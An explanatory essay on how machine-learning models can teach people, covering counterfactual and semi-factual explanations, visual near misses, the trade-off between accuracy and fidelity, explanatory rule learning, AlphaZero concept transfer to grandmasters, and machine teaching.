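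Researchers also measure the distance in a network's hidden layers, where the problem of units is worse. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes no outputs, but it makes distances measured in the first of those layers ten times larger. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes a partial remedy, which is to divide each distance by the total variance of the layer's activations. That makes networks easier to compare, but a loan applicant still learns nothing from a distance between activations.

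### Searching for a counterfactual

An applicant can do more with a case than with a distance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find one by running something like training in reverse. Training adjusts a model's weights while the data stay fixed. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input x′ to minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

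Here f(x′) is the model's output for the changed case, and y′ is the output the explainee wants. The first term penalises outputs that differ from y′, and the second penalises distance from the original case. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The loan model shows why λ has to grow. With a target score of 60 and the squared straight-line distance as d, the search settles at 58.9 when λ is 1, which is still a refusal, and at 59.9 when λ is 10. A system that uses this method should therefore check the decision on the final case before showing it.

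For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature typically varies in the data, and adding up the results. Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 4 for debt. Raising income by 7.5 adds 0.75 to the distance, while lowering debt by 5 adds 1.25, so the search selects the increase in income. Such a sum tends to produce counterfactuals that change few features, because each further unit of a feature adds the same amount to the distance, and the distance is smallest when the whole change goes into the feature that moves the model's output most per unit of distance. With a squared distance, each further unit adds more than the last, which spreads the change over many features.

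The choice of distance measure can greatly change the result. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unscaled squared distance, the result was a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible, and an exam score of 20.6. Dividing by each feature's standard deviation gave 2.9 and 34.1. With the MAD-weighted sum, only the exam score had to change, to 34.9.

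For the two black students among their five examples, the counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white, so the model was using race. Race did not change in the counterfactuals for the white students, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this is no evidence that race was irrelevant to the prediction. Similarly, an applicant told "with an income of 52.5 you would have been approved" does not learn whether debt matters. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to teach how the model works in general.

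A change that is small after scaling by the data may still seem large to a person. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) argues that users may judge the effort of a change differently than the model's designer assumed. It proposes a model of how people choose between counterfactuals, based on a two-day study with 41 participants in credit application scenarios. Effort matters to an applicant who wants a loan, but much less to a loan officer who only wants to predict the model's decisions.

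### Several counterfactuals at once

Several counterfactuals are often tied for nearest. If the MAD of income in the example above were 6 instead of 10, raising income alone and lowering debt alone would both give a distance of 1.25, as would every mixture of the two, such as 3.75 more income and 2.5 less debt. If a system shows only one of these, its choice is arbitrary, and the explainee can't see that.

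The obvious reply is to show several. Wachter and colleagues start their search from different random inputs and keep the different results. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, choose the whole set together with a method called DiCE, which minimises

(average error) + λ₁ × (average distance from the original) − λ₂ × (diversity)

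The error term is zero once a counterfactual is safely across the boundary, so pushing it towards a more extreme output does not reduce the error further. The diversity term is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)². This is 0 for identical cases, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3, so moving them very far apart adds little. After the search, an optional step restores features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the decision stays changed.

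On four datasets about income, credit and reoffending, nearly all the counterfactuals that DiCE returned were valid and distinct, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten. Simpler methods returned more duplicates or cases that didn't change the decision as the number requested grew. Diversity increased the distance from the original case, since a varied set has to include cases further away. More options also mean more reading, and Mothilal and colleagues say people might find the choice burdensome.

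They also tested whether a learner could rebuild the local boundary from the examples. The learner was a nearest-neighbour classifier, given only the original case and its counterfactuals, that assigned each new case the class of the closest one. They compared its predictions with the model's on 1,000 random points around the original, using F1. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the learner identifies most cases of the counterfactual class and wrongly assigns few others to it. On the income data, with four counterfactuals and test points close to the original, the learner scored 0.44. LIME, which fits a linear model to 5,000 samples around the case, scored 0.19. The learner also scored higher than LIME in most other settings.

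The comparison is favourable, but 0.44 is a low score for a learner tested so close to the case it was trained on. Sets chosen without the diversity term usually scored about the same. Part of the difficulty comes from the learner, a nearest-neighbour classifier. Given a refusal at an income of 45 and an approval at 52.5, it puts the boundary halfway between them, at 48.75, and wrongly predicts approval for someone with an income of 50. An approved case at 60, though further from the refusal, would have put the boundary at 52.5 and given the correct prediction.

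A person can avoid this mistake. An officer who reads that 52.5 is the *least* income that would change the decision knows the exact boundary for that debt, so the caption is as informative as the case. Mothilal and colleagues present the learner as a stand-in for a rational user and say the real test is a behavioural study.

### Ranges instead of points

A counterfactual on the boundary is fragile. An applicant who aims for an income of 52.5 but reaches 52.4 is refused again. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, look instead for a box of counterfactuals, which gives a range of values for each feature. Every combination within those ranges must change the decision. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it would approve the application at any salary between $50,000 and $54,200.

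For the loan model, suppose the box extends 1 thousand either side of its centre on both features. The worst corner has an income 1 lower and a debt 1 higher than the centre, so its score is 5 lower. The centre must therefore score at least 65. The nearest such box covers incomes from 47.1 to 49.1 and debts from 9.4 to 11.4, and its centre is 5.55 from the applicant instead of 4.16. A wider box would give the applicant more room for error but require a larger change.

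In a neural network, the worst point in the box is not obvious in advance. The method of Maragno and colleagues finds the nearest counterfactual, then searches the box around it for the worst point. If that point is on the wrong side of the boundary, the method adds it to a list of points that must be on the right side and looks for a new centre. It repeats these steps until no point in the box is on the wrong side. The method works for decision trees, collections of trees and neural networks, but it treats categorical features, such as type of employment, as fixed.

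The guarantee covers small differences in the applicant's figures but not changes to the model. Maragno and colleagues prove that a slight change in the model's weights can make a box of any size fail. For example, if the lender raises the cut-off from 60 to 70, most of the box above is no longer approved.

A range is also a weak teaching tool because it covers only part of the approved region. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 15 is outside the box, although the model would approve them with a score of 75. Someone who hears "between $50,000 and $54,200" may conclude that a salary of $60,000 is too high. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 236 people in which ranges improved estimates of house prices and increased reliance on the AI, but did not help people predict the AI's output.

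### Cases that keep the same decision

Researchers who retrieved past cases as explanations developed semi-factuals after noticing that the nearest case was not always the most convincing. Suppose a bank refuses Mary a loan. It could point to Belinda, who has the same figures and was also refused. But Sally, who was refused despite a much better credit score, is a more convincing example because her case implies that Mary would have been refused even with Sally's score.

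Several methods can find such a case, and some use a counterfactual as a guide. KLEOR takes the nearest case of the other class and looks for a case of the original class that lies between the two, as close as possible to the other class. The chosen case lies near the boundary and helps a learner locate it. Most Distant Neighbour (MDN) searches only the original's class for a case that shares most of the original's features but has an extreme value on one. This case shows how far that feature can move without changing the decision.

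Aryal and Keane (2024) compared eight methods on seven datasets in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* and found that using counterfactuals as a guide made no consistent difference. MDN had the best average rank, but no method did well on all five measures, which included distance from the original and the number of features changed. MDN is their own method, and they had revised its scoring after an earlier version changed too many features. The comparison involved no users, and they describe the few existing user studies as flawed.

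In experiments by McCloy and Byrne in 2002, reading counterfactuals led people to judge an event more of a cause of the outcome, while reading semi-factuals led them to judge it less of one. An applicant who hears "even if your income were 52, the model would refuse you" may therefore conclude that income hardly matters, when an income of 52.5 thousand would have been enough. Showing the counterfactual at 52.5 as well should prevent this.

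Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, try to make semi-factuals more useful by adding a reason. In their example, a customer who asked for a $20,000 loan learns that a request for $65,000 would also have succeeded, because of a fair credit score. The method looks for a large change in one feature that leaves the decision and the other features much as they were. It then moves from the original case to the semi-factual in small steps and estimates each feature's contribution to the decision at every step. If the changed feature's contribution falls while another feature's rises, the explanation gives the second feature as the reason. This pattern appeared in 89% of about 10,000 good semi-factuals from earlier methods. It can't appear in the loan model because that model is linear, so debt contributes −45 for this applicant whatever the income. A linear model would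 need a different kind of reason.

In March 2026 Aryal and Keane reported two preference studies, each with 15 people who judged 32 loan scenarios. In the first, people chose between a bare semi-factual and one with the added reason. They judged the version with the reason more useful in 69% of scenarios where the loan was accepted and 80% where it was refused. In the second, neither version included a reason, and people preferred semi-factuals that the method rated as good to those it rated as bad in 69% of accepted and 81% of refused scenarios. These preferences are fairly strong for such simple changes, but the samples are tiny and all the scenarios were about loans. Participants also chose the explanation that seemed the most useful feedback for a customer, and nobody tested whether it helped them predict another decision. People may like a reason because it makes a refusal sound less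 arbitrary.

### Boundary pairs in software testing

Software testers have long used pairs of cases from either side of a boundary, because programs often fail where their behaviour changes. In a typical pair, the program accepts one email address and rejects another that differs only in having two dots in a row. Automated tools can now find such pairs, but a tester may not see why a particular pair marks a boundary.

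In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to explain 20 boundary pairs from four programs, which checked email addresses, formatted file sizes, created dates and computed body mass index. The language model received a short description of each program and each pair's two inputs and outputs, but not the code, so its explanations were post-hoc rationalisations. Each had to be under 150 characters. Twenty-seven software professionals rated the explanations for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness without knowing that a language model had written them. Of the ratings, 63.5% were positive and 17% were negative.

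One explanation, for a pair of dates in the years 199 and 200, wrongly said that the year in the output grew from three digits to four. The program had printed 0199 and 0200. The explanation's ratings for usefulness and correctness were much lower than usual. This error was easy to catch because the outputs were on the screen. A false claim about a rule that the pair did not display would be harder to notice, so high ratings are weaker evidence that such a claim is correct.

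In comments and interviews, participants asked for more pairs around the same boundary, and for explanations that describe valid behaviour first and then what makes an input invalid. Both suggestions would also suit the loan officer, since one pair locates the boundary at only one point. Akbarova and colleagues listed seven requirements for future tools based on what professionals wanted, including these two, links to the relevant standards and the option to question an explanation. They did not test whether meeting the requirements makes professionals' predictions more accurate.

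### Changes too small to see

Distance to the boundary is hardest to interpret for images. Suppose a linear classifier has 150,000 inputs, about as many as in a small colour photograph, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Every weight has a size of 0.01, and the image's score is 15 points short of the boundary. Changing every input by 0.01 in the right direction moves the score by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, which flips the output even though the two images would look almost identical.

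Deep networks have the same weakness. Wachter and colleagues point out that, under a suitable distance, searching for a counterfactual is the same calculation as searching for an adversarial perturbation, a tiny change meant to fool a classifier. The nearest counterfactual to a photograph may therefore look just like the photograph. It correctly shows that the model is sensitive to such changes, which matters to a security engineer. But it does little to help someone predict how the model will classify ordinary photographs, which rarely contain such perturbations.

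Wachter and colleagues suggest that the changed images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close. One way to ensure this is to restrict the search, for example by keeping each feature within the range seen in training or by letting the user rule out certain changes. Mothilal and colleagues also filter out combinations that cannot occur. On their income data, more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were impossible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age. Aryal and Keane's 2026 method estimates how common each kind of case is in the data (its density) and rejects those whose density is too far from the average.

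With these restrictions, the measured distance is to the nearest *plausible* case with a different decision, which may be much further away than the boundary. The result also depends on someone's idea of what is plausible, or on a second model of the data. A lender whose past borrowers were all salaried might rule out a farmer's irregular income as implausible, which would hide how the model behaves on the applicants it has the least data on.

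Other methods search the internal space of a generative model, so every candidate is something the generator can produce. PIECE finds features of an image that would be unusual in the other class and changes them step by step to more typical values, and a generator turns the result into an image. The last image before the decision changes is a semi-factual. C2C-VAE moves part of the way from the embedding of the original case to that of a guide case from the other class (a fifth of the way in the tests in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*).

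Such a search can still produce odd cases. Aryal and Keane found that methods that generate new cases gave less plausible semi-factuals than methods that select existing ones. C2C-VAE ranked fifth of eight for plausibility and last for the number of features it left unchanged, and its semi-factuals were often hard to distinguish from cases of the other class. These tests all used tabular data, where selecting real cases works well, so the ranking may not hold for images. For images, the choice is often between the nearest counterfactual, whose changes nobody can see, and one with visible changes that partly reflect the generator, as with the digits that shaded from 4 into 9.

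### When showing the boundary invites gaming

An applicant who knows where the boundary is can also lie about being on the other side of it. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, study this problem for lenders and others who publish past cases with their decisions. They assume that applicants can misreport their features only up to a certain distance, know what type of model the lender uses, and consider every model of that type that fits the published cases. In this setting, applicants lie only if doing so raises their estimated chance of approval enough to justify the risk.

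For applicants with a debt of 15, the true cut-off is an income of 52.5. If the lender publishes a refusal at 52 and an approval at 53, an applicant with an income of 52 can turn certain refusal into certain approval by claiming 53. If the lender publishes cases at 45 and 60 instead, the applicant knows only that the cut-off is somewhere between them. If every position is equally likely, the same lie raises the applicant's estimated chance of approval by only 1/15, or about 7 percentage points.

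Margin-distancing applies this idea by withholding every example whose score is too close to the cut-off. If the lender withheld all examples scoring within 10 points of 60, applicants with a debt of 15 would see no examples with incomes between 47.5 and 57.5. The method aims to withhold as little as possible while keeping lies unattractive. It rules out counterfactuals because they are at the boundary by design.

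Yan and Zhang prove that withholding more examples never makes applicants more certain, for a class of linear models under strict conditions on the data and on applicants' prior beliefs. The result can fail if any of these conditions isn't met. In one of their counterexamples, a lie still raises the chance of approval by at least a third, however many examples the lender withholds. In experiments on credit data, withholding examples generally reduced certainty, but some neural networks remained easy to game in the worst case when applicants knew the exact settings used in training.

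The method also treats every change in an applicant's figures as a lie. But an applicant who really pays off 5 thousand of debt is doing what the counterfactual was meant to encourage, and a lender that checks payslips and bank records has less reason to hide the boundary from applicants. The lender could also show a trainee loan officer the cases at 52 and 53, provided that the officer keeps them confidential, and publish only those at 45 and 60.

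Applicants near the boundary bear most of the loss to applicants, although they could change the decision with the least effort and would benefit most from knowing how. Yan and Zhang found that the loss also differs between groups, so withholding the same band of scores from everyone can leave some groups with fewer relevant examples than others.

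## How can a model teach the difference between two classes?

A lesson about classes teaches what separates one class from another, such as approved applicants from refused ones or one species of bird from another. The cases in the lesson serve only to teach this difference. One of the oldest ways to choose them is to use near misses, which are examples that lie just outside a class, ideally because they differ from its members in only one respect.

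### Near misses

The idea comes from Patrick Winston's *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples* (1970), a thesis on programs that learn concepts from scenes of toy blocks. A person chose the examples the program learned from. According to *A Blocks World Learning Example*, a set of teaching notes, the program takes one known instance as its first definition of the concept, generalises the definition to include other instances, and then restricts it to exclude near misses.

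Suppose the concept is an arch, made of two standing blocks with a third lying across them. A learner who has seen a red arch and a blue one can ignore colour. The learner then sees the same blocks with the two standing ones pushed together, labelled "not an arch". Only the gap has changed, so the gap must be essential. If the top block had also been missing, the learner could not tell which change explained the label.

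The same approach works for people. *Comprehension, Correction and Competence* (Schmid, 2024) describes a tutoring system that teaches primary school children to identify trees by the shape and margin of their leaves. It shows a leaf with saw-like teeth next to a wavy-toothed leaf from another category, so that the children learn to look at the margin.

A near miss teaches only about the feature that differs, just as a counterfactual that changes only income doesn't show whether debt matters. Someone also has to decide what counts as one feature, which is easy for incomes and leaf margins but hard for photographs, where the smallest possible difference is a single pixel.

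### Swapping parts of two photographs

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, build something like a near miss from two photographs that a network assigns to different classes. Their method looks for a small set of regions that change the network's answer when copied from the second photograph into the first.

The copying takes place inside the network. For birds, the last convolutional layer represents a photograph as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 512 numbers in each. The method replaces one cell of the first photograph with one cell of the second, runs the remaining layers and records the probability of the second class. It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 replacements, keeps the one that gives the highest probability, and repeats until the predicted class changes. This took 5.3 replacements on average for similar species and 7.4 for random pairs of species. The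 learner sees both photographs with the chosen regions marked.

A lesson about two classes should not depend much on which photographs were used to produce it. Goyal and colleagues found that the first region chosen in a photograph stayed the same 78% of the time when they used a different photograph of the second species, but only 42% of the time when they changed the second species. This suggests that the method finds something about the pair of classes. But the two marked regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time, and in one example the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The network had no such hybrids in its training data, so its response to them may be a poor guide to how it tells real birds apart.

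Goyal and colleagues tested the explanations as lessons on 26 graduate students in machine learning. Each short session taught one pair of species, called Alpha and Bravo, with nine training photographs and five test photographs. During training, students could compare each photograph with an example of each species, and they received feedback when they chose the wrong species. They had neither the examples nor the feedback during the test. The sessions differed only in the feedback.

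| Feedback after a wrong answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| The answer was wrong | 71.1% |
| Region most important for the predicted class (Grad-CAM) | 74.3% |
| Regions to swap between the two species | 78.8% |

This is weak evidence for swapping. The confidence level was 87% for its advantage over plain feedback and only 51% for its advantage over Grad-CAM, both below the usual standard of 95%. In a smaller test with nine people who knew no machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with the swapped regions and 61.7% without an explanation.

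*SCOUT* (2020) reports a much larger effect with a similar design. It used two species that people could not tell apart by colour alone, and darkened everything outside the marked regions so that learners could not use other cues. After studying ten pairs of photographs, learners classified new birds without aids. Those who had seen the marked regions were right 95% of the time, compared with 77% for those who had seen whole photographs and 60% for those who had seen random regions. The learners who saw whole photographs had more information but presumably did not know where to look. The experiment covered only one pair of species, and masking may help less where the difference is spread over the whole bird.

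*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) allows swaps only between regions that show the same body part, to avoid swapping heads with legs. It also uses several photographs of the second species at once. By its own measure, its explanations matched body parts 27% more consistently than a competing method's, and it reports better results than earlier methods in teaching people to classify birds.

### Highlighting what matters in one image

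A simpler lesson marks the important parts of one image at a time and leaves the comparison to the learner. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) makes a heat map for each image from the last convolutional layer of a network. The map weights each of the layer's outputs by how much that output counts towards the correct class. After each answer, the learner sees the correct label, and the display alternates between the image and its heat map every half second.

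The experiment ran on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with about 40 people for each type of lesson and subject. Each person saw 20 teaching images and then classified 20 new ones without feedback. Some lessons used random images, and others used images chosen by an algorithm that simulates a learner. The version of the algorithm that used heat maps favoured typical images with compact heat maps.

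| Lesson | Butterflies (5 species) | Retinal scans (3 diagnoses) | Chinese characters (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, labels | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Random images, labels and heat maps | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| Chosen images, labels | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| Chosen images, labels and heat maps | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |

The first two rows are the clearest test of the heat maps because they differ in nothing else. The gain was about 2 percentage points for butterflies and 12 for the other two subjects. Retinal scans are well aligned and have no distracting background, which allows precise heat maps. The butterflies were photographed in the wild, and three of the five species are easy to confuse.

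With Chinese characters, the complete method did worse than random images with heat maps. The algorithm gave every learner the same sequence, and its fourth image was badly misleading. It showed the same character as the third but looked very different, and most learners got it wrong. Mac Aodha and colleagues suspected that the problem was the network's embedding, which the algorithm used to estimate how similar images would seem to a person. They built a new embedding from the judgments of 51 people and rated the heat maps by hand, and accuracy rose from 46.4% to 65.4%. Since they changed both at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new embedding.

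### Teaching the subject or teaching the model

All of these experiments scored learners against the true species, diagnosis or character, and none tested whether learners could predict the network's answer. The two often differ, since Goyal and colleagues' bird network, for example, classified only 79.4% of its test photographs correctly. Mac Aodha and colleagues also removed training images that their best simple classifier got wrong, and drew every heat map for the correct class even when the network would have chosen another. Both choices make sense in a lesson about butterflies, but they remove the cases that could show a learner where the model makes mistakes.

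A model can help teach people about a subject, such as birds or loans, or about the model itself. When the aim is to teach the subject, the measure of success is how often the learner's answers are correct. When the aim is to teach how the model behaves, including its errors, the measure is fidelity, which is how often a person correctly predicts the model's output. Teaching explanations in Sheh and Monteath's sense have the second aim, so the results with birds and butterflies are only indirect evidence for them.

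The loan model shows how a lesson can serve one aim and harm the other. Suppose 100 people apply. For 80 of them, who are employees, the model approves exactly those who would repay. The other 20 are retirees with an income of 20, no debt and large savings. All of them would repay, but the model does not use savings and refuses them with a score of 40. A loan officer could receive either of two lessons:

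| Lesson | Accuracy on who would repay | Fidelity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants have an income of at least 30 plus one and a half times their debt | 80% | 100% |
| Good applicants meet that condition or have large savings | 100% | 80% |

An officer who already knew about savings but accepted the first lesson would predict the model better but judge loans worse. The second lesson would improve the loan judgments of an officer who had learned the model's rule, but the officer would predict the model less well after assuming that it considered savings too.

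This conflict has a simple formula when there are two classes and a person gives the same answer to both questions. Whenever the model is wrong, that answer matches either the truth or the model, but never both. If the model is wrong in a share e of cases, then

accuracy + fidelity ≤ 2 − e

When e is 20%, the two can add up to at most 180%. If the model is never wrong, they are always equal, which may be why people confuse them.

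The limit disappears if the officer distinguishes the two questions. An officer who knows both lessons, and knows which one describes the model, can predict that the model will refuse a retiree and also see that the refusal is a mistake. So it matters whether the same cases are captioned "good applicants" or "applicants the model approves".

### Differences in words

Marking a region of an image shows learners where two classes differ, but not how. If the beak is marked, the difference might be its colour, its length or its curve. Words can name the difference. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2018 system by Hendricks and others that explains in a sentence why an image belongs to one class and not another. It requires people to label the attributes of the training images first. A separate model writes the sentences, so they may mention attributes the classifier didn't use. *Making Heads or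 Tails* instead adds words for the parts and attributes that contributed most to the classifier's decision.

A verbal explanation of how two classes differ may not distinguish them from other classes. Schmid repeats an example from the literature on explanation, in which a system labels a picture "beetle" and someone asks why it is not a spider. Saying that the animal has six legs is enough to answer the question, but a learner who took this as the definition of a beetle would also call every ant a beetle. Nor could anyone learn every contrast separately in the bird dataset that Goyal and colleagues used, because its 200 species form 19,900 pairs.

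### Rules that help and rules that harm

Some learning programs produce their results as explicit rules, which are easier to put into words. In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning, which Schmid summarises. Weak machine learning makes better predictions as it gets more data. Strong machine learning must also express what it has learned in symbols. Ultra-strong machine learning must also teach it to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied the training data alone. This standard is about teaching the subject. The effect of an explanation is

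average score after examples and explanation − average score after examples alone

and it can be negative.

*Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2021) reports both positive and negative effects in one experiment. The researchers' program learned rules for winning noughts and crosses. Earlier trials with the game itself had shown no consistent effect, partly because adults already played it well. The researchers therefore disguised it as the Island Game, in which players claim territories and win by holding a whole island or three of the same resource. The rule for winning in two moves is to move so that the player has two pairs and the opponent has none. A pair is two of the three territories needed, with the third still free. The rule for winning in three moves is to form a pair, let the opponent block it, and then be in a position to win in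 two.

Participants answered 15 questions, studied nine training positions and then answered 15 more. Everyone learned which training moves were right, and half the participants also received explanations in words and pictures based on the program's rules. The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group. The explanations made no difference on wins in one move. The group with explanations scored higher than the other group on wins in two moves in the second test (p = 0.028), but its score on wins in three moves fell after it received the explanations (p = 0.005).

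Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". To help, a rule must be small enough to learn, and applying it must take less effort than solving the problem directly. Participants' written descriptions of their strategies suggested that online participants could handle rules with about two clauses and a small group of students about four. The rule for three moves has seven clauses, so people may have learned only part of it. The rule for one move is short but saves no effort, because anyone can find an immediate win by looking for one. This account is sensible, but the limits of two and four come from the same experiment they help explain.

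### Explanations from language models

In the 2021 study, people wrote the templates that turned rules into sentences, which takes expert work for every new subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead. One program learned rules for finding faults in electrical circuits. Two language models trained on code described the rules in plain English, a third combined their descriptions into an explanation, and a panel of language models scored the results. Experts then chose from the highest-scoring explanations. For one of the three tasks, they had to reject some that ignored the structure of the circuit.

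The rules describe a strategy for choosing the most informative test, which is the one that divides the possibilities as evenly as it can. If any one of eight gates could be faulty, a test that divides them four and four yields one bit of information, while a test that separates one gate from the other seven yields about 0.54 bits. Participants learned the strategy on circuits. The final questions covered circuits, blocked water pipes and searching for a number in an ordered list, and the same strategy works for all three.

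Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 also read short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three subjects (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). The language models' explanations therefore did not meet Michie's standard, and on this main test the experts' explanations did not either.

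The experts' explanations did help on circuits among the 56 people who had done best on their first question. Those who received them scored about one standard deviation higher than similar people in either of the other groups. Ai and colleagues suggest that brevity made the difference, since the experts stated the core rule in a few words and the language models wrote at length. They had not planned this comparison, and a single question is a crude measure of ability, so the result needs to be repeated.

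The panel's scores were a poor guide to what people would learn. The panel rated explanations from the new method above the hand-written templates of earlier studies, including the Island Game templates that had helped people win in two moves. The explanations in the trial came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in early 2025. Newer models may write better lessons, but a developer who relied on ratings from language models could not tell whether they did.

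### AlphaZero and the four grandmasters

AlphaZero is a chess program from DeepMind that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in the network that humans lack and teach them to top players. They released a longer preprint in October 2023.

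They represent a concept as a list of numbers v, which defines a direction in one layer of the network. To find one, they take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with lines that it considered and rated lower. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the positions at step t of the better and worse lines, they look for

the smallest Σ|vᵢ| such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

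The concept is therefore more present in the preferred line at every step. Keeping the sum small sets most of the numbers to zero, which removes irrelevant information. A list of only zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version must exclude it. Concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, use the reverse inequality.

They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, chose different moves. This favours ideas that the program learned late in training. They focused on two late layers in which positions from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than positions from human games, 8,269 against 7,857 in one of them. Most of the candidate concepts then failed one of two tests:

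- **Teachability.** The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. For comparison, Schut and colleagues trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each v from the main directions in human games, and then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match however many they used. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

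Fewer than 2 in 100 candidate concepts remained. "Novel" here describes directions in AlphaZero's network, so a concept could pass the test even if grandmasters already knew it under another description.

To turn a concept into a lesson, Schut and colleagues searched for prototypes, which are other positions where the same v satisfies the inequality along the whole of AlphaZero's preferred line. Each prototype became a puzzle with AlphaZero's move as the solution. The preprint names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the results are anonymous. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1 they solved puzzles. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, but no name or description of the concept. In phase 3 they solved new puzzles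 on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published paper gives +6 for the fourth player, which matches the preprint's percentages but not 7 out of 15. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

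The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two, so the ordinary standard error across concepts cannot be less than about 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than the paper suggests.

Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. Randomly assigning puzzles to the two phases guards against a deliberately easier second set, but with so few puzzles, one set could still be easier by chance. The players may also have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. A group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions in phase 2 would have tested it,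 but the study included such a comparison only for the student network, not for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues reasonably call the study a proof of concept.

One puzzle contains a near miss. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black and then retreated it to the same square. The two lines can lead to nearly identical positions in which White has given up the queen, but White is better if Black's pawn has moved and lost if it has not. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. On another concept, valuing space above material, a player found AlphaZero's move in a phase 1 puzzle but rejected it in a phase 3 puzzle.

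A "correct" answer in this study is a move that matches AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with the model. Since AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, agreement is also a reasonable measure of good chess, so the two aims of teaching nearly coincide. They still differ because the players were asked for the best move, not AlphaZero's. According to the preprint, players in phase 3 often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. Some of them may have learned more about how AlphaZero plays than their scores show.

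## Which examples teach a person most about a model?

Schut and colleagues chose chess positions that illustrated a concept, without modelling what each grandmaster already knew. Machine teaching, by contrast, chooses examples to suit the learner. The Research Council of Norway describes it as the inverse of machine learning. The teacher already has the concept and looks for the smallest training set from which a given learner will infer it. When the aim is to explain a model, the learner is a person and the concept is all or part of the model's behaviour.

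### A threshold between 0 and 1

*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) uses a simple concept to show how much a teacher can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Each item is a number between 0 and 1, white if it is below an unknown threshold and black otherwise. To locate the threshold to within 0.01, the learner needs a white item and a black item no more than 0.01 apart.

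| Who picks the examples | Gap that remains after n examples | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (they are random) | About 2/(n + 1) on average | About 200 |
| The learner | 1/2ⁿ | 7 |
| A teacher who knows the threshold | As small as the teacher likes | 2 |

Zhu gives a gap of 1/(n + 1) for random examples, but that is the average distance between neighbouring items. The gap that contains the threshold is about twice as wide, because the threshold is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. In active learning, the learner chooses the examples, and does much better by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. Each question halves the range, so seven questions reduce it to 1/128, or about 0.008. A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.7 needs only two examples, 0.695 labelled white and 0.705 labelled black.

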